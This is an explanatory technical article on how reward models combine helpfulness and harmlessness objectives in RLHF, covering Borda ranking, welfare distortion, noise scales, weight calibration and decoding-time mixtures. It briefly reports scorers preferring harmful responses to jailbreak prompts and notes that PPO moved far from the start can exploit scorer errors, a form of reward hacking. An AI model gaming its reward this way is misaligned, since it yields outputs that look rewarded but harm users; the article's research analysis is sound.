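Siththaranjan and colleagues compare the Borda ranking with average utility. If raters judge without noise within each context, a response's Borda score is its percentile rank among all responses, averaged over contexts, which compresses extreme utilities. In their example, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions. Telling students about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income families, greatly helps a minority and slightly bores the majority. This information has high average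 utility but a low Borda score, because it loses most comparisons.

The two rankings provably agree when hidden context changes each response's utility by an amount drawn independently from the same distribution, provided the distribution's shape meets a mild condition. Ordinary rater noise roughly fits this description, but a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness does not, because it affects some responses far more than others. No algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

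A practical test applied scorers trained on the Anthropic data to pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get a model to do something it should refuse. One response in each pair was safe and the other was harmful.

| Training labels | Scorer prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
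| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, pooled, with risk-averse scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row comes from a model that returns a distribution of possible scores for each response and ranks responses by its first percentile. A response that is excellent by one standard and terrible by the other gets a wide distribution and therefore a low rank. Without this pessimistic ranking, the same model preferred the harmful response in 32.1% of pairs, more often than the ordinary pooled scorer.

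A related model, which fits a mean and a variance, also detected the pooling. It could attribute 89% of the variation in utility to the responses themselves for helpfulness labels, 77% for harmlessness labels and 53% for the two combined.

In the experiment, a scorer trained on pooled labels was far worse at rejecting harmful responses than a harmlessness scorer. The experiment did not include a weighted sum of the two specialized scorers, so it does not show whether adding scores would have worked better than pooling labels. It also tested only scorers, not language models trained with them.

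### How much average utility can pooling lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) quantifies worst-case welfare distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, so a value of 1 is optimal. Welfare distortion is different from probability distortion, and a method can have one without the other.

In this setting, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, choosing a over b with probability σ(κ(u(a) − u(b))), where κ is the same for everyone. At κ = 4.6, a user picks a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 only 1% of the time. The developer sees unlimited comparisons from a mixed population, but no labels identifying the users.

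Some loss is then unavoidable. Suppose 2.3% of users get a utility of 1 from response x and 0 from any other, while the rest get 0 from x and 0.01 from every other response. The minority chooses x 99% of the time and the majority chooses it 49% of the time, so x wins almost exactly half of its comparisons overall. Comparisons between the other responses are also even. Yet x has an average utility of 0.023, while the others have 0.0098. Because the sigmoid flattens out, a utility difference a hundred times as large moves the probability by only about forty times as much. The win rates don't distinguish x from the other responses, and a method that picks at random among many responses will have a welfare distortion of about 2.34.

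| Method and setting | Worst-case welfare distortion |
|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about κ/2 |
| One pooled reward model, no limit on KL divergence | At least about κ, at most of order κ² |
| One pooled reward model, limited KL divergence | Grows at least exponentially in κ |
| The same, with pairs whose members are not drawn independently | No upper bound |
| Nash learning | About κ/2 in all these settings |

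The entries are for large κ. At κ = 4.6, the precise upper bound for the pooled reward model without a KL limit is 5.5. Nash learning replaces the reward model with a game. The goal is a language model whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any rival model within the allowed KL divergence.

The exponential case arises because comparisons and training can concentrate on different responses. In the construction by Gölz and colleagues, nearly every comparison involves a popular response c, so the fit is accurate for c and poor for the rarely compared pair a and b. The reference model almost never produces c, and the KL limit keeps c rare during training. That leaves a and b, and training favors the worse one because its fitted score is higher. These are worst cases constructed for the proofs, and they don't show how large the loss is when developers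 draw the comparisons from the reference model itself.

The bounds apply to one reward model fitted to mixed labels, not to a sum of separately trained scorers. Gölz and colleagues note that many comparisons from a single utility function would determine that function up to a constant, which allows a perfect welfare distortion of 1. Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness provide such comparisons for each objective. The sum then ranks responses by average utility across the objectives, as long as κ, and hence the noise, is the same for each.

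### Unanimous preferences that the fit reverses

Social choice theorists also judge voting rules by axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule should satisfy. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests two of them. Pareto optimality requires the rule to rank a above b if everybody prefers a to b. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some available ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule returns that ranking.

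The result assumes that each response has a fixed list of numerical features, that the reward is a weighted sum of those features, and that each rater ranks all the responses by a weighted sum of the same features. Then, for some populations of raters, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to everyone's comparisons violates both axioms, as does fitting with a wide range of other convex losses.

Fitting a linear model can reverse a unanimous preference because every comparison affects the same few weights. Halpern and colleagues explain that widening the gaps on many other comparisons can lower the loss by more than getting the unanimous pair wrong raises it. This could not happen if every response had its own independent score, because a response that everybody prefers to another also has at least as high a win rate against every third response, and so has a higher Borda score. Majority consistency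 fails even with independent scores, as the example with a, b and c shows.

Ge and colleagues construct a different rule that satisfies both axioms, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates them less often than a linear Bradley-Terry fit does on synthetic and real preference data.

If the separate scorer for each objective rates a above b and every weight is positive, the weighted sum does too, because every term of the combined gap is positive. But each scorer is fitted to many raters' labels, so it may already rank a pair in the opposite order from the one all the raters agreed on.

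### Letting raters answer "incomparable"

So far raters have had to pick a winner. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, allow four answers: a is better, b is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable because each is better in some respect. Their multi-objective Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a strength and makes its probability proportional to that strength. If S is the sum of the gaps on d objectives and D is their standard deviation, the strengths are

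- a is better: exp(S/2)
- b is better: exp(−S/2)
- equivalent: exp(α)
- incomparable: exp(γ√d·D + β)

The constants α and β describe how readily the rater gives the last two answers, and γ describes the rater's sensitivity to conflict. The standard deviation is zero when all the gaps are equal and large when they have opposite signs. The probabilities below use two objectives with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5.

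| Gaps on the two objectives | a is better | b is better | Equivalent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 3 and −3 | 8% | 8% | 21% | 64% |
| 3 and 3 | 84% | 0.2% | 11% | 4% |

An ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives 50% in both of the first two rows, but the extra answers here distinguish the stark trade-off from the pair of equal responses.

The model still settles the trade-off by addition. The odds of "a is better" over "b is better" are exp(S/2)/exp(−S/2) = exp(S), so among raters who give a clear preference, the probability of preferring a is still the sigmoid of the raw sum. In the example at the start of this section, the 94% would still hold for those raters.

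Unlike separate scorers, this model learns about several objectives from one overall question, so the answers don't fully determine the utilities for each objective. They do determine the total utility of each response. With two objectives, they also determine the separate utilities, except for which objective is which and the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities fit the answers equally well.

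Fitting is also harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the behavior they want can have a convex loss when there are two or more objectives, so training may stop at a suboptimal solution. They can find the best solution efficiently for two objectives when the number of features is fixed, but leave three objectives as an open problem. Their demonstration uses a small grid world, not a language model. It is also unclear whether raters would reserve "incomparable" for real trade-offs or use it whenever a question is confusing.

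### Disagreeing raters and conflicting objectives

The same formulas apply to one rater who sometimes judges by one quality and sometimes by another, and to two raters who each judge by a different quality. In both cases, the pooled labels follow a mixture of the two preference distributions, and a single reward model fitted to them ranks responses by Borda score.

The remedy depends on what information is missing. When labels mix several objectives, the developer, who wrote the instructions, can record which question each label answers. Using a separate scorer for each objective then removes the hidden context, but the developer has to choose how to weight the scores. When labels mix raters with different preferences, separating them requires knowing who gave each label and having enough comparisons from each person or group. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater cannot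 distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per rater can be enough to recover the distribution of views, under structural assumptions about how preferences vary.

Using separate scorers for helpfulness and harmlessness does not address disagreement within either criterion. The "incomparable" option would also not reveal a dispute over whether a blunt response is harmful, because each rater has a clear preference. A model that returns a distribution of scores could flag the response as contested, but would not show whether the conflict was between people or between standards.

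Raters, unlike objectives, can also change the preferences they report in response to the method. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda voting can reward people for misreporting their preferences. For example, a rater who wants a to win may rank its closest rival last, even if they think that rival is the second-best answer.

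## Why do equal weights not give equal influence?

Suppose that for a typical pair of answers, 95% of raters agree on which is more helpful, but only 65% agree on which is more harmless. The corresponding Bradley-Terry score gaps are 2.94 and 0.62, so in an equally weighted sum helpfulness has nearly five times the influence of harmlessness. If answer a wins by the typical gap on helpfulness and loses by the typical gap on harmlessness, the sum favors a by about 2.3, which gives a 91% probability that a is preferred. Helpfulness alone would give 95%, so losing on harmlessness lowers the probability by only four percentage points.

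The developer may not have intended this. A score gap is a utility difference Δu_k divided by the noise scale s_k, so

combined gap = (w₁/s₁)Δu₁ + … + (w_K/s_K)Δu_K

The effective weight on each objective is the chosen weight divided by the noise scale. If typical answers differ by the same amount of utility on both objectives, harmlessness judgments must be 4.8 times as noisy. Equal weights on the scores are then weights of 4.8 to 1 on the utilities, with harmlessness getting the smaller weight.

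Noise that affects every objective equally does less harm. Careless raters, for example, may shrink all the gaps by the same factor, which lowers the total weight but doesn't change the ranking. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, a paper on consumer choice, models some differences between consumers this way, scaling down all the attribute weights together for those who choose more randomly.

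### What 65% agreement can mean

Economists who model choices between products or travel routes have studied this ambiguity for decades. They use the logit model, which reduces to the Bradley-Terry model when there are two options. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, write the probability of choosing option i as

P(i) = exp(αV_i) / (exp(αV_1) + … + exp(αV_J))

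where V is a weighted sum of the option's attributes, with weights β, and α is the scale parameter. This α is the inverse of the noise scale, so a larger α means less noise. Choices determine only the product αβ, so the usual normalization of α to 1, which *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) still describes, does not measure the noise. According to *Nested logit* (2026), the variance of each error is π²/(6α²), so four times the error variance means half the score gap.

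A gap of 0.62 therefore has at least two possible explanations. The two answers may be almost equally harmless, with a utility difference of 0.62 and a noise scale of 1. Or one answer may be far more dangerous, with a utility difference of 2.94, but raters may struggle to see this because the noise scale is 4.8. Adding raters would only make the 65% estimate more precise. Asking each rater twice could distinguish indecision from disagreement between raters, but it would not reveal the size of the utility difference either.

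Readers of fitted coefficients can easily forget this ambiguity. In *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, Davis, Burton and Kragt use two choice experiments to show that reported parameters change with arbitrary normalization decisions, and they cite published papers that overlooked this. Hess and Rose criticize attempts to estimate noise and tastes separately in models where both vary randomly between people. They argue that such models fit better because their distributions are more flexible, and that the better fit is not evidence that the noise has been isolated.

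Outside information can help. Hess and Rose exempt models that tie the noise to measurable features of the respondent or the choice, including one in a 1993 paper by Swait and Louviere. For reward models, one such feature might be the rater's expertise. If 90% of toxicologists but only 65% of lay raters prefer the same response in a pair, and both groups care equally about the danger, the lay raters' noise scale is about 3.5 times as large as the toxicologists'. This estimate depends on the assumption of equal concern, and it compares two groups on one objective, so it doesn't convert harmlessness into units of helpfulness.

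Economists do that kind of conversion by dividing the coefficient on travel time, for example, by the coefficient on cost, which gives the amount a traveler would pay to save a minute. α cancels because both coefficients come from the same choices. Separately trained scorers learn from different judgments with different noise, so the ratio of their gaps still contains the ratio of the noise scales. A developer needs judgments that take both objectives into account to cancel that ratio.

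### Near-certain preferences

Raising the preference probability from 99% to 99.9% on one objective adds 2.3 logits, slightly more than the 2.2 added by raising it from 50% to 90% on another, even though the latter change turns indifference into a clear preference. The slope of the logit at probability p is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at 50%, about 100 at 99% and about 1,000 at 99.9%. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably distinguish a response that beats a good reference 99% of the time from one that beats it 99.9% of the time, and expect a person would see little difference.

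Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, prove a general result about this. Let p and q be two preference probabilities, and let P be the probability that results from adding their gaps. For any number M, however large, there are values of p and q at which P changes more than M times as fast as p. The theorem covers every model in which the probability is a smooth, strictly increasing and symmetric function of the score difference, running from 0 to 1. For the Bradley-Terry model the rate of change is

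P(1 − P) / (p(1 − p))

The paper is about three options on a single objective, where p and q link the first option to the third through the second. The same formula gives the sum of two objectives with weights of one. Suppose 99% of raters prefer a on helpfulness and 2% prefer it on harmlessness. The combined probability is 67%, and it moves about 22 times as fast as the helpfulness probability. If one training run puts helpfulness at 0.9801 and another puts it at 0.9999, the combined probabilities are 0.50 and 0.995. (The paper prints 0.96 for the second, but its formula gives 0.995.)

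The combined probability is this sensitive only when the two objectives conflict. For the rate to exceed M while p is high, q must be below 1/(1 + M), which is under 5% for a rate of 20. When both probabilities are 0.99, the combined probability is so close to 1 that the rate is only 0.01. If p and q were equally likely to take any values, the rate would exceed 2 in about 7% of cases and 10 in about 0.3%. Such cases would be rare, but in them one answer wins overwhelmingly on one objective and loses overwhelmingly on the other.

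Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for the effect in a trained language model. They made datasets of stated preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird, fixing the first preference at 99%, varying the second from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and leaving out the third pair. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with DPO, using three random seeds, and asked each model 200 times about each tested pair. The preference on the missing pair swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. But some large swings occurred outside the regions where the theory predicts sensitivity, which they tentatively attributed to the model's existing biases and optimization difficulties. The experiment is stronger evidence for sensitivity in general than for the exact formula, and it did not combine objectives.

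### Training time as a hidden weight

Besides noise, a scorer's scale depends on whether the network can put every training pair in the labeled order. If it can, the data are what statisticians call perfectly separable, and the gaps between scores keep growing during training, as they do with unanimous raters.

The growth slows over time. In the simplest case, where training can freely adjust a single gap g, the gap rises at a rate proportional to 1 − σ(g), which is roughly exp(−g) once g is large. The gap then grows like the logarithm of training time, so every tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3. This is the same increase needed to move the preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999, but it happens with no new information from raters.

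Regularization, a penalty on large values, stops the growth at a point that depends on its strength. If the developer adds ρg²/2 to the loss, the gap g settles where 1 − σ(g) = ρg, which is about 3.4 for ρ = 0.01 and 5.2 for ρ = 0.001. Two developers who train on identical comparisons can therefore get scorers on different scales. A developer who trains the helpfulness scorer for longer than the harmlessness scorer may also be giving helpfulness more weight.

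### Four answers for one pair

The common fixes give different results for the conflicting pair at the start of this section because they make different assumptions about what the weights should mean.

| Method | Probability of preferring a | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 0.91 | Score gaps are already in the right units |
| Divide by the standard deviation | 0.50 | Typical differences on each objective matter equally |
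| Calibrate on held-out comparisons | 0.91 | Gaps should match rater agreement on each objective |
| Fit weights to overall verdicts | 0.63 | Overall verdicts reflect the right priorities |

For the second row, we assume that the standard deviations are in the same ratio as the typical gaps. For the third, we assume that the 95% and 65% already match held-out data. The fourth uses invented verdicts, described below.

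### Dividing by the standard deviation

A scorer's standard deviation across a sample of responses is the standard deviation of utility divided by the noise scale. When a developer divides the scores by it, the noise scale cancels exactly:

(u/s) / (SD(u)/s) = u/SD(u)

The scale differences this removes can be large. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines two training rewards, one between 0 and 1 and another whose size depends on the model's vocabulary. Neither is a Bradley-Terry score. When the rewards were added before normalizing, the second outweighed the first roughly tenfold in the training gradient, and accuracy fell. Normalizing each reward separately before adding avoided this.

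However, standardization implicitly weights each reward by the inverse of its spread in the sample. In a batch of recipe questions where all the answers are harmless, the harmlessness scores might have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the helpfulness scores one of 2. After standardization, a harmlessness gap of 0.2 counts as much as a helpfulness gap of 4, so a 55% preference between two harmless answers can cancel a 98% preference for the recipe that works.

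Developers can reduce this problem by measuring the spread once, over a broad set of prompts. *ORPG* (2026) calibrates its helpfulness and safety scores with fixed statistics from a held-out part of its training data, then gives both objectives a weight of one. The result still depends on which prompts are in that subset. Whatever the sample, standardization only equalizes spread, so if a typical difference in harmlessness matters three times as much as a typical difference in helpfulness, the developer still has to give harmlessness three times the weight.

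### Calibrating on held-out comparisons

Another fix is to compare each scorer's predictions with judgments held out from its training. If the scorer gives a gap of 4.6, which implies a 99% preference probability, to pairs on which only 90% of raters agree, dividing its scores by 2.1 restores the correct gap of 2.2. The developer can find this divisor by minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss on the held-out pairs. One divisor per scorer is enough if the scorer exaggerates all its gaps by the same factor.

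This corrects for training time and regularization but not for noise in the judgments, because even a perfectly calibrated harmlessness scorer gives a reward gap of 0.62 when 65% of raters agree.

Some methods with "calibration" in their names correct problems other than scale. *CHARM* (2025) addresses reward models that overrate the responses of particular language models. For each language model, it adds a constant to the scores of that model's responses, chosen so that the predicted win rates match those on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. These constants shift one language model's scores relative to another's, but they cannot change the scale of the reward model.

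*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lee, Li et al., 2025) replaces each score with an average win rate. The original model generates 16 images for each text prompt, and an image's calibrated reward is its average probability of beating the other 15. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change this reward, which lies between 0 and 1. Raising an image's average win rate from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to its reward.

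Using win rates reduces the imbalance between objectives but does not remove it. With two answers, an objective with typical agreement of 95% gives win rates of 0.95 and 0.05, a difference of 0.90. An objective with typical agreement of 65% gives a difference of 0.30. The first objective therefore has three times the influence of the second, down from nearly five times.

The win rates also depend on each scorer's original units. Two of the three scorers in the experiments were not Bradley-Terry models. One rates an image's beauty from 1 to 10, and Lee and colleagues apply the sigmoid directly to differences in that rating. The other estimates the probability that an image matches the text, and they divide one image's probability by the sum of both images' probabilities. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 become a win rate of only 53%. Raising both probabilities to a power before dividing would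 change the win rate, and hence the scorer's influence on the sum.

Lee and colleagues trained the image model SDXL on image pairs chosen in two ways. One method used the sum of calibrated rewards. The other took as preferred the images that no other image matched or beat on all three rewards, and as rejected those at the opposite extreme. With the group's own training loss, both versions beat the original model 61.2% of the time on overall preference. On beauty, the sum version won 75.0% of the time and the other 79.2%. These win rates come from the same reward models that guided the training. The results suggest that summation is not the best way to choose pairs even when the rewards are calibrated. Because every sum in the comparison used calibrated rewards, the results do not show how much calibration improved on a raw sum.

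### Fitting the weights to overall verdicts

Fitting a logistic regression to raters' overall verdicts gives weights that convert both rewards to a common unit. Suppose that when two answers tie on harmlessness and differ by the typical gap of 2.94 on helpfulness, 80% of raters prefer the more helpful one overall. When the answers tie on helpfulness and differ by 0.62 on harmlessness, 70% prefer the more harmless one. The logits of 80% and 70% are 1.39 and 0.85. Dividing each logit by the corresponding gap gives weights of 0.47 for helpfulness and 1.37 for harmlessness.

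Harmlessness needs nearly three times the weight because its scores are on a smaller scale. For the conflicting pair, the combined gap is 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54, so the predicted preference for a is 63% instead of 91%.

*REMOR* (2025) takes this approach to automated peer review. It scores several aspects of each review and fits their weights to human preferences from a competition between human-written and AI-written reviews. One version adds L1 regularization, a penalty proportional to the size of each weight, to avoid overfitting. Because this penalty can push weights to zero, the paper then smooths them so that no aspect is dropped.

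An L1 penalty also depends on the units of the scores. In the example above, it penalizes harmlessness nearly three times as much as helpfulness, only because noisy judgments produce small score gaps, which need large weights. Standardizing the scores before the regression prevents this. The choice of unit does not decide the final balance here, because the fitted weights can compensate for it.

Developers can also use overall verdicts while training the scorers. *ReWorld* (2026) trains one reward model with four outputs to judge videos for robotics. It warns that one output might range from 0.1 to 0.2 and another from 1 to 5, which would make a simple sum meaningless. It therefore adds a Bradley-Terry loss on the weighted total, with the same weights that are used later. These weights stay fixed while training adjusts the scales of the outputs to fit them.

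Fitted weights reflect what swayed the raters. In the earlier example of two answers about a medicine, most raters could not tell which dose was safe. The dose would therefore have little effect on their overall verdicts, and a regression would give it little influence, however dangerous the error. The regression also needs pairs in which the objectives vary separately. If the more helpful answer is nearly always the more harmless one too, many combinations of weights predict the verdicts about equally well, and the data provide little evidence of how to weigh the objectives when they conflict.

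### Weights that depend on the prompt

One set of weights may not suit every prompt, because safety matters more for a question about poisons than for one about algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model with a gating layer, a small network that takes the prompt as input and outputs a weight for each objective. The weights are non-negative and sum to one.

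ArmoRM first learns 19 objectives from eight datasets of numerical ratings, so its scores are predicted ratings, not logits. Many of these scores rise with the length of a response, so ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, chosen so that the adjusted score has zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. It then freezes the scorers and trains the gating layer with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten datasets of pairwise preferences. Because the gating weights always sum to one, a multiplier, β, sets the total weight.

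ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. The Bradley-Terry model that supplied its underlying network scored 83.6. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8%, and from reasoning, where it rose from 86.4% to 97.3%. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. ArmoRM also had new training data and a correction for length, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the gating layer.

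Unlike fixed weights, a gating layer can adapt to noise that varies by topic. But it learns from overall labels, so it misses whatever they fail to capture. When the labels come from ten sources, it may also learn which standard each dataset's raters applied to the kind of prompt in that dataset.

### Lower weights for high-entropy rules

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, choose weights without fitting them to preferences. They had the language model Llama3-70B-Instruct rate responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and measured the entropy of each rule's ratings. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate at picking the response people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on Anthropic's dataset and −0.96 on another safety dataset,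 PKU-SafeRLHF.

The weight on rule k is proportional to exp(−H_k/τ), where H_k is the entropy of the rule's ratings and τ = 2. With natural logarithms, a rule that spreads its ratings evenly over five levels gets 45% of the weight of a rule that always gives the same rating. Li and colleagues tested several ways of weighting the outputs of the same kind of multi-output reward model on RewardBench's safety tasks.

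| Weights | Safety, overall | Do Not Answer task | Answering harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.2% | 81.6% | 65.3% |
| Uniform | 85.5% | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Gating layer | 86.0% | 77.2% | 73.6% |
| ENCORE | 88.5% | 91.9% | 72.4% |

Here the gating layer scored only half a point higher than uniform weights. ENCORE's gain over uniform weights came mostly from Do Not Answer, a set of requests that a model should refuse. With a different underlying model, ENCORE still outscored uniform weights, 83.1% to 77.7%, but the largest gain was on harmless prompts that look dangerous, where the score rose from 42.0% to 68.8%.

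A rule can have low entropy without being informative. A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, even though it never distinguishes between two responses. A rule that perfectly separates safe from unsafe responses has higher entropy if both kinds are common. Under the paper's theorem, training would give a "maximally entropic" rule almost no weight, but the term there means a rule that does not rate correct responses above incorrect ones. The theorem is therefore about accuracy, and the evidence linking entropy to accuracy is the correlations across ten rules.

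ENCORE also gives less weight to unreliable objectives, whereas the formula for a single overall error gives more weight to noisy ones. They differ because they start from different scores. ENCORE's outputs predict ratings, and an unreliable rating can add large errors to the total. A Bradley-Terry scorer has already divided the gaps between its scores by the noise scale, so a developer who lowers an objective's weight because raters disagree penalizes it twice for the same noise.

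## What does a model trained on the combined reward produce?

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the developer wants the language model π that maximizes

(average of R(x, y) over the responses that π writes) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model. If π could be any probability distribution over responses, the best choice would be

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

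where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, solve the formula for R and substitute it into the quantity above, which becomes β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

For two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, along with any constant that the scorers add for that prompt:

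π*(a|x)/π*(b|x) = π_ref(a|x)/π_ref(b|x) × (combined odds of a over b)^(1/β)

In the earlier example, weights of one half combined preference probabilities of 0.90 on helpfulness and 0.30 on harmlessness into odds of 1.96. If the reference model writes a and b equally often, the optimal model at β = 1 writes a 1.96 times as often as b. At β = 0.1, it writes a about 850 times as often.

Doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β, so the total weight determines how far the trained model moves from the reference model. A developer who adds a third objective with a weight of one and leaves β unchanged therefore also weakens the penalty relative to the combined reward.

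### A mixture of specialists

Now suppose the developer trains a separate model π_k on each objective, always with the same β. Each specialist's optimum is proportional to π_ref × exp(r_k/β). Raising each specialist to its objective's weight and multiplying gives

π₁^w₁ × … × π_K^w_K ∝ π_ref^(w₁ + … + w_K) × exp((w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K)/β)

If the weights sum to one, the right-hand side is the optimum for the combined reward, so a model trained perfectly on that reward is the rescaled geometric mean of the specialists. This mean is the logarithmic opinion pool applied to whole responses. If the weights sum to W instead, the product needs an extra factor of π_ref^(1 − W).

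In this invented example, the two objectives have equal weights.

| Response | Helpfulness specialist | Harmlessness specialist | Trained on the sum | One specialist picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful but risky | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Fairly good on both | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Safe but useless | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The model trained on the sum of the two rewards produces the middle response more than twice as often as either model trained on only one of them, because each single-reward model almost never produces the other's most common response.

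Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, use this identity to avoid training on the combined reward. Their method, multi-objective decoding, runs all the specialists to choose each token (a word or part of a word). It scores every possible next token by raising each specialist's probability for it to the power of that objective's weight and multiplying the results, then picks the token with the highest score. The developer can change the weights for each request without retraining, but has to keep several models in memory.

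The identity holds for whole responses, so applying it to single tokens is an approximation. Suppose both specialists begin an answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40%. After "No" they continue identically, but after "Yes" each has its own ending, which the other almost never writes. Mixing them token by token makes "Yes" the more likely opening. In the true mixture, answers that begin with "Yes" are rare, because each is nearly impossible under one of the specialists. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that decoding token by token may degrade performance.

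They tested multi-objective decoding on specialist models they had trained from Llama 2 7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On summaries of Reddit posts, with eleven weightings of quality and faithfulness, it generally scored higher than models retrained on the weighted sum of the rewards. Retraining did better when the objectives were harmlessness and humor. These comparisons do not control for distance from the reference model, so a higher score may partly reflect a greater distance.

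The method also combined three existing models, tuned for coding, safety and general quality. On a coding test, the three models scored between 26% and 42% on their own. The mixture scored 22% with roughly equal weights and 45% with a weight of 0.75 on the coding model. These models differ in size and training method, so the identity does not strictly apply to them.

### What a high score can buy

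At the ideal optimum, adding the rewards introduces no error, but it lets a high score on one objective make up for a low score on another. Suppose the reference model writes responses a and b equally often, and a scores 3 points higher than b on helpfulness and 1 point lower on harmlessness. With weights of one half, a's combined reward is 1 point higher. At β = 1, the share of a rises from 50% to 73%, so the average helpfulness score rises by 0.69 and the average harmlessness score falls by 0.23. The model becomes less harmless even with perfect training on the sum, because it can gain helpfulness here only by giving up some harmlessness.

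Wang and colleagues object to this even when the exchange rate is fair. In their earlier example, one response beats the references with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.90, and another with 0.45 and 0.99. Training on the raw sum leaves the relative frequency of the two responses unchanged. If the goal is a response that is good on both objectives, and the two judgments are independent, the first succeeds with probability 0.81 and the second with 0.45. The model should then favor the first by about 1.8 to 1 at β = 1, and by nearly 400 to 1 at β = 0.1.

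The raw score causes a related problem even with a single objective. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, their odds are 99 and 999. At β = 1, training multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about ten, although the difference discussed earlier is barely noticeable. If the reward were the logarithm of the probability instead of the logarithm of the odds, the factor would be 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

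### Deriving the log-sigmoid rule

The alternative that Wang and colleagues propose follows from a different statement of the goal. They want the model to write what the reference model would write, but only when it is good. A response counts as good on an objective if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference response. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of good responses is

π_ref(y|x) × P(good | x, y), rescaled to add up to one

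This matches the formula for the optimum at β = 1 if the reward is log P(good | x, y). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of being good on objective k is the sigmoid of the gap between the response and the reference response. If the judgments on different objectives are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability of being good on all of them is a product, and its logarithm is the sum

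R(x, y) = log σ(r₁(x, y) − r₁(x, ref₁)) + … + log σ(r_K(x, y) − r_K(x, ref_K))

The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which here is the probability that the response loses to the reference. The rule therefore behaves like a weighted sum whose weights depend on the response. For the response with win probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99, a small increase in the weak objective's score has a weight of 0.55, while the same increase in the strong objective's score has a weight of only 0.01.

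The two judgments aren't independent when the same feature of a response influences both. A sarcastic sentence, for example, might strike some raters as both unhelpful and harmful, and others as neither. This hardly matters in the example above, because whatever the dependence, the first response is good on both objectives with a probability between 0.80 and 0.90, and the second with a probability between 0.44 and 0.45. In closer cases, dependence can change the order. If one response has probabilities of 0.80 and 0.80 on the two objectives, and another has 0.70 and 0.95, their products are 0.64 and 0.67, so the rule ranks the second higher. But if the raters who approve of a response on one objective tend to be the ones who approve of it on the other, the true probabilities of being good on both can be as high as 0.80 and 0.70, in which case the first response is better.

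Near-duplicate objectives violate the assumption more seriously. If a developer uses separate scorers for toxicity and offensiveness, and raters nearly always give the same verdict on both, the rule counts one defect twice.

### The 2024 experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the rule with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained one reward model per objective from T5-base, a network with 220 million parameters. For the language model, they fine-tuned PaLM 2 XXS, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, on the preferred responses in the helpfulness data. They then optimized it separately with PPO, using a range of KL penalties, and with best-of-k (their name for best-of-N), using up to 191 samples per prompt.

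The comparison baseline was a raw weighted sum of the rewards, reported at the best helpfulness weight between 0.1 and 0.9. The best weight was 0.5 for best-of-k and 0.6 for PPO. A larger reward model, T5-XXL, scored the responses. A response won if it scored above the starting model's median response on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

By this measure, the log-sigmoid rule beat the best raw sum in both best-of-k and PPO. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain in best-of-k, and in PPO runs that stayed close to the starting model, to the requirement of being good on both objectives, because a model has little room to exploit errors in the scorers in these settings. When PPO moved the model farther from its starting point, the raw sum's win rate declined and the log-sigmoid rule's advantage grew. The two scores of a typical response were also closer together under the log-sigmoid rule.

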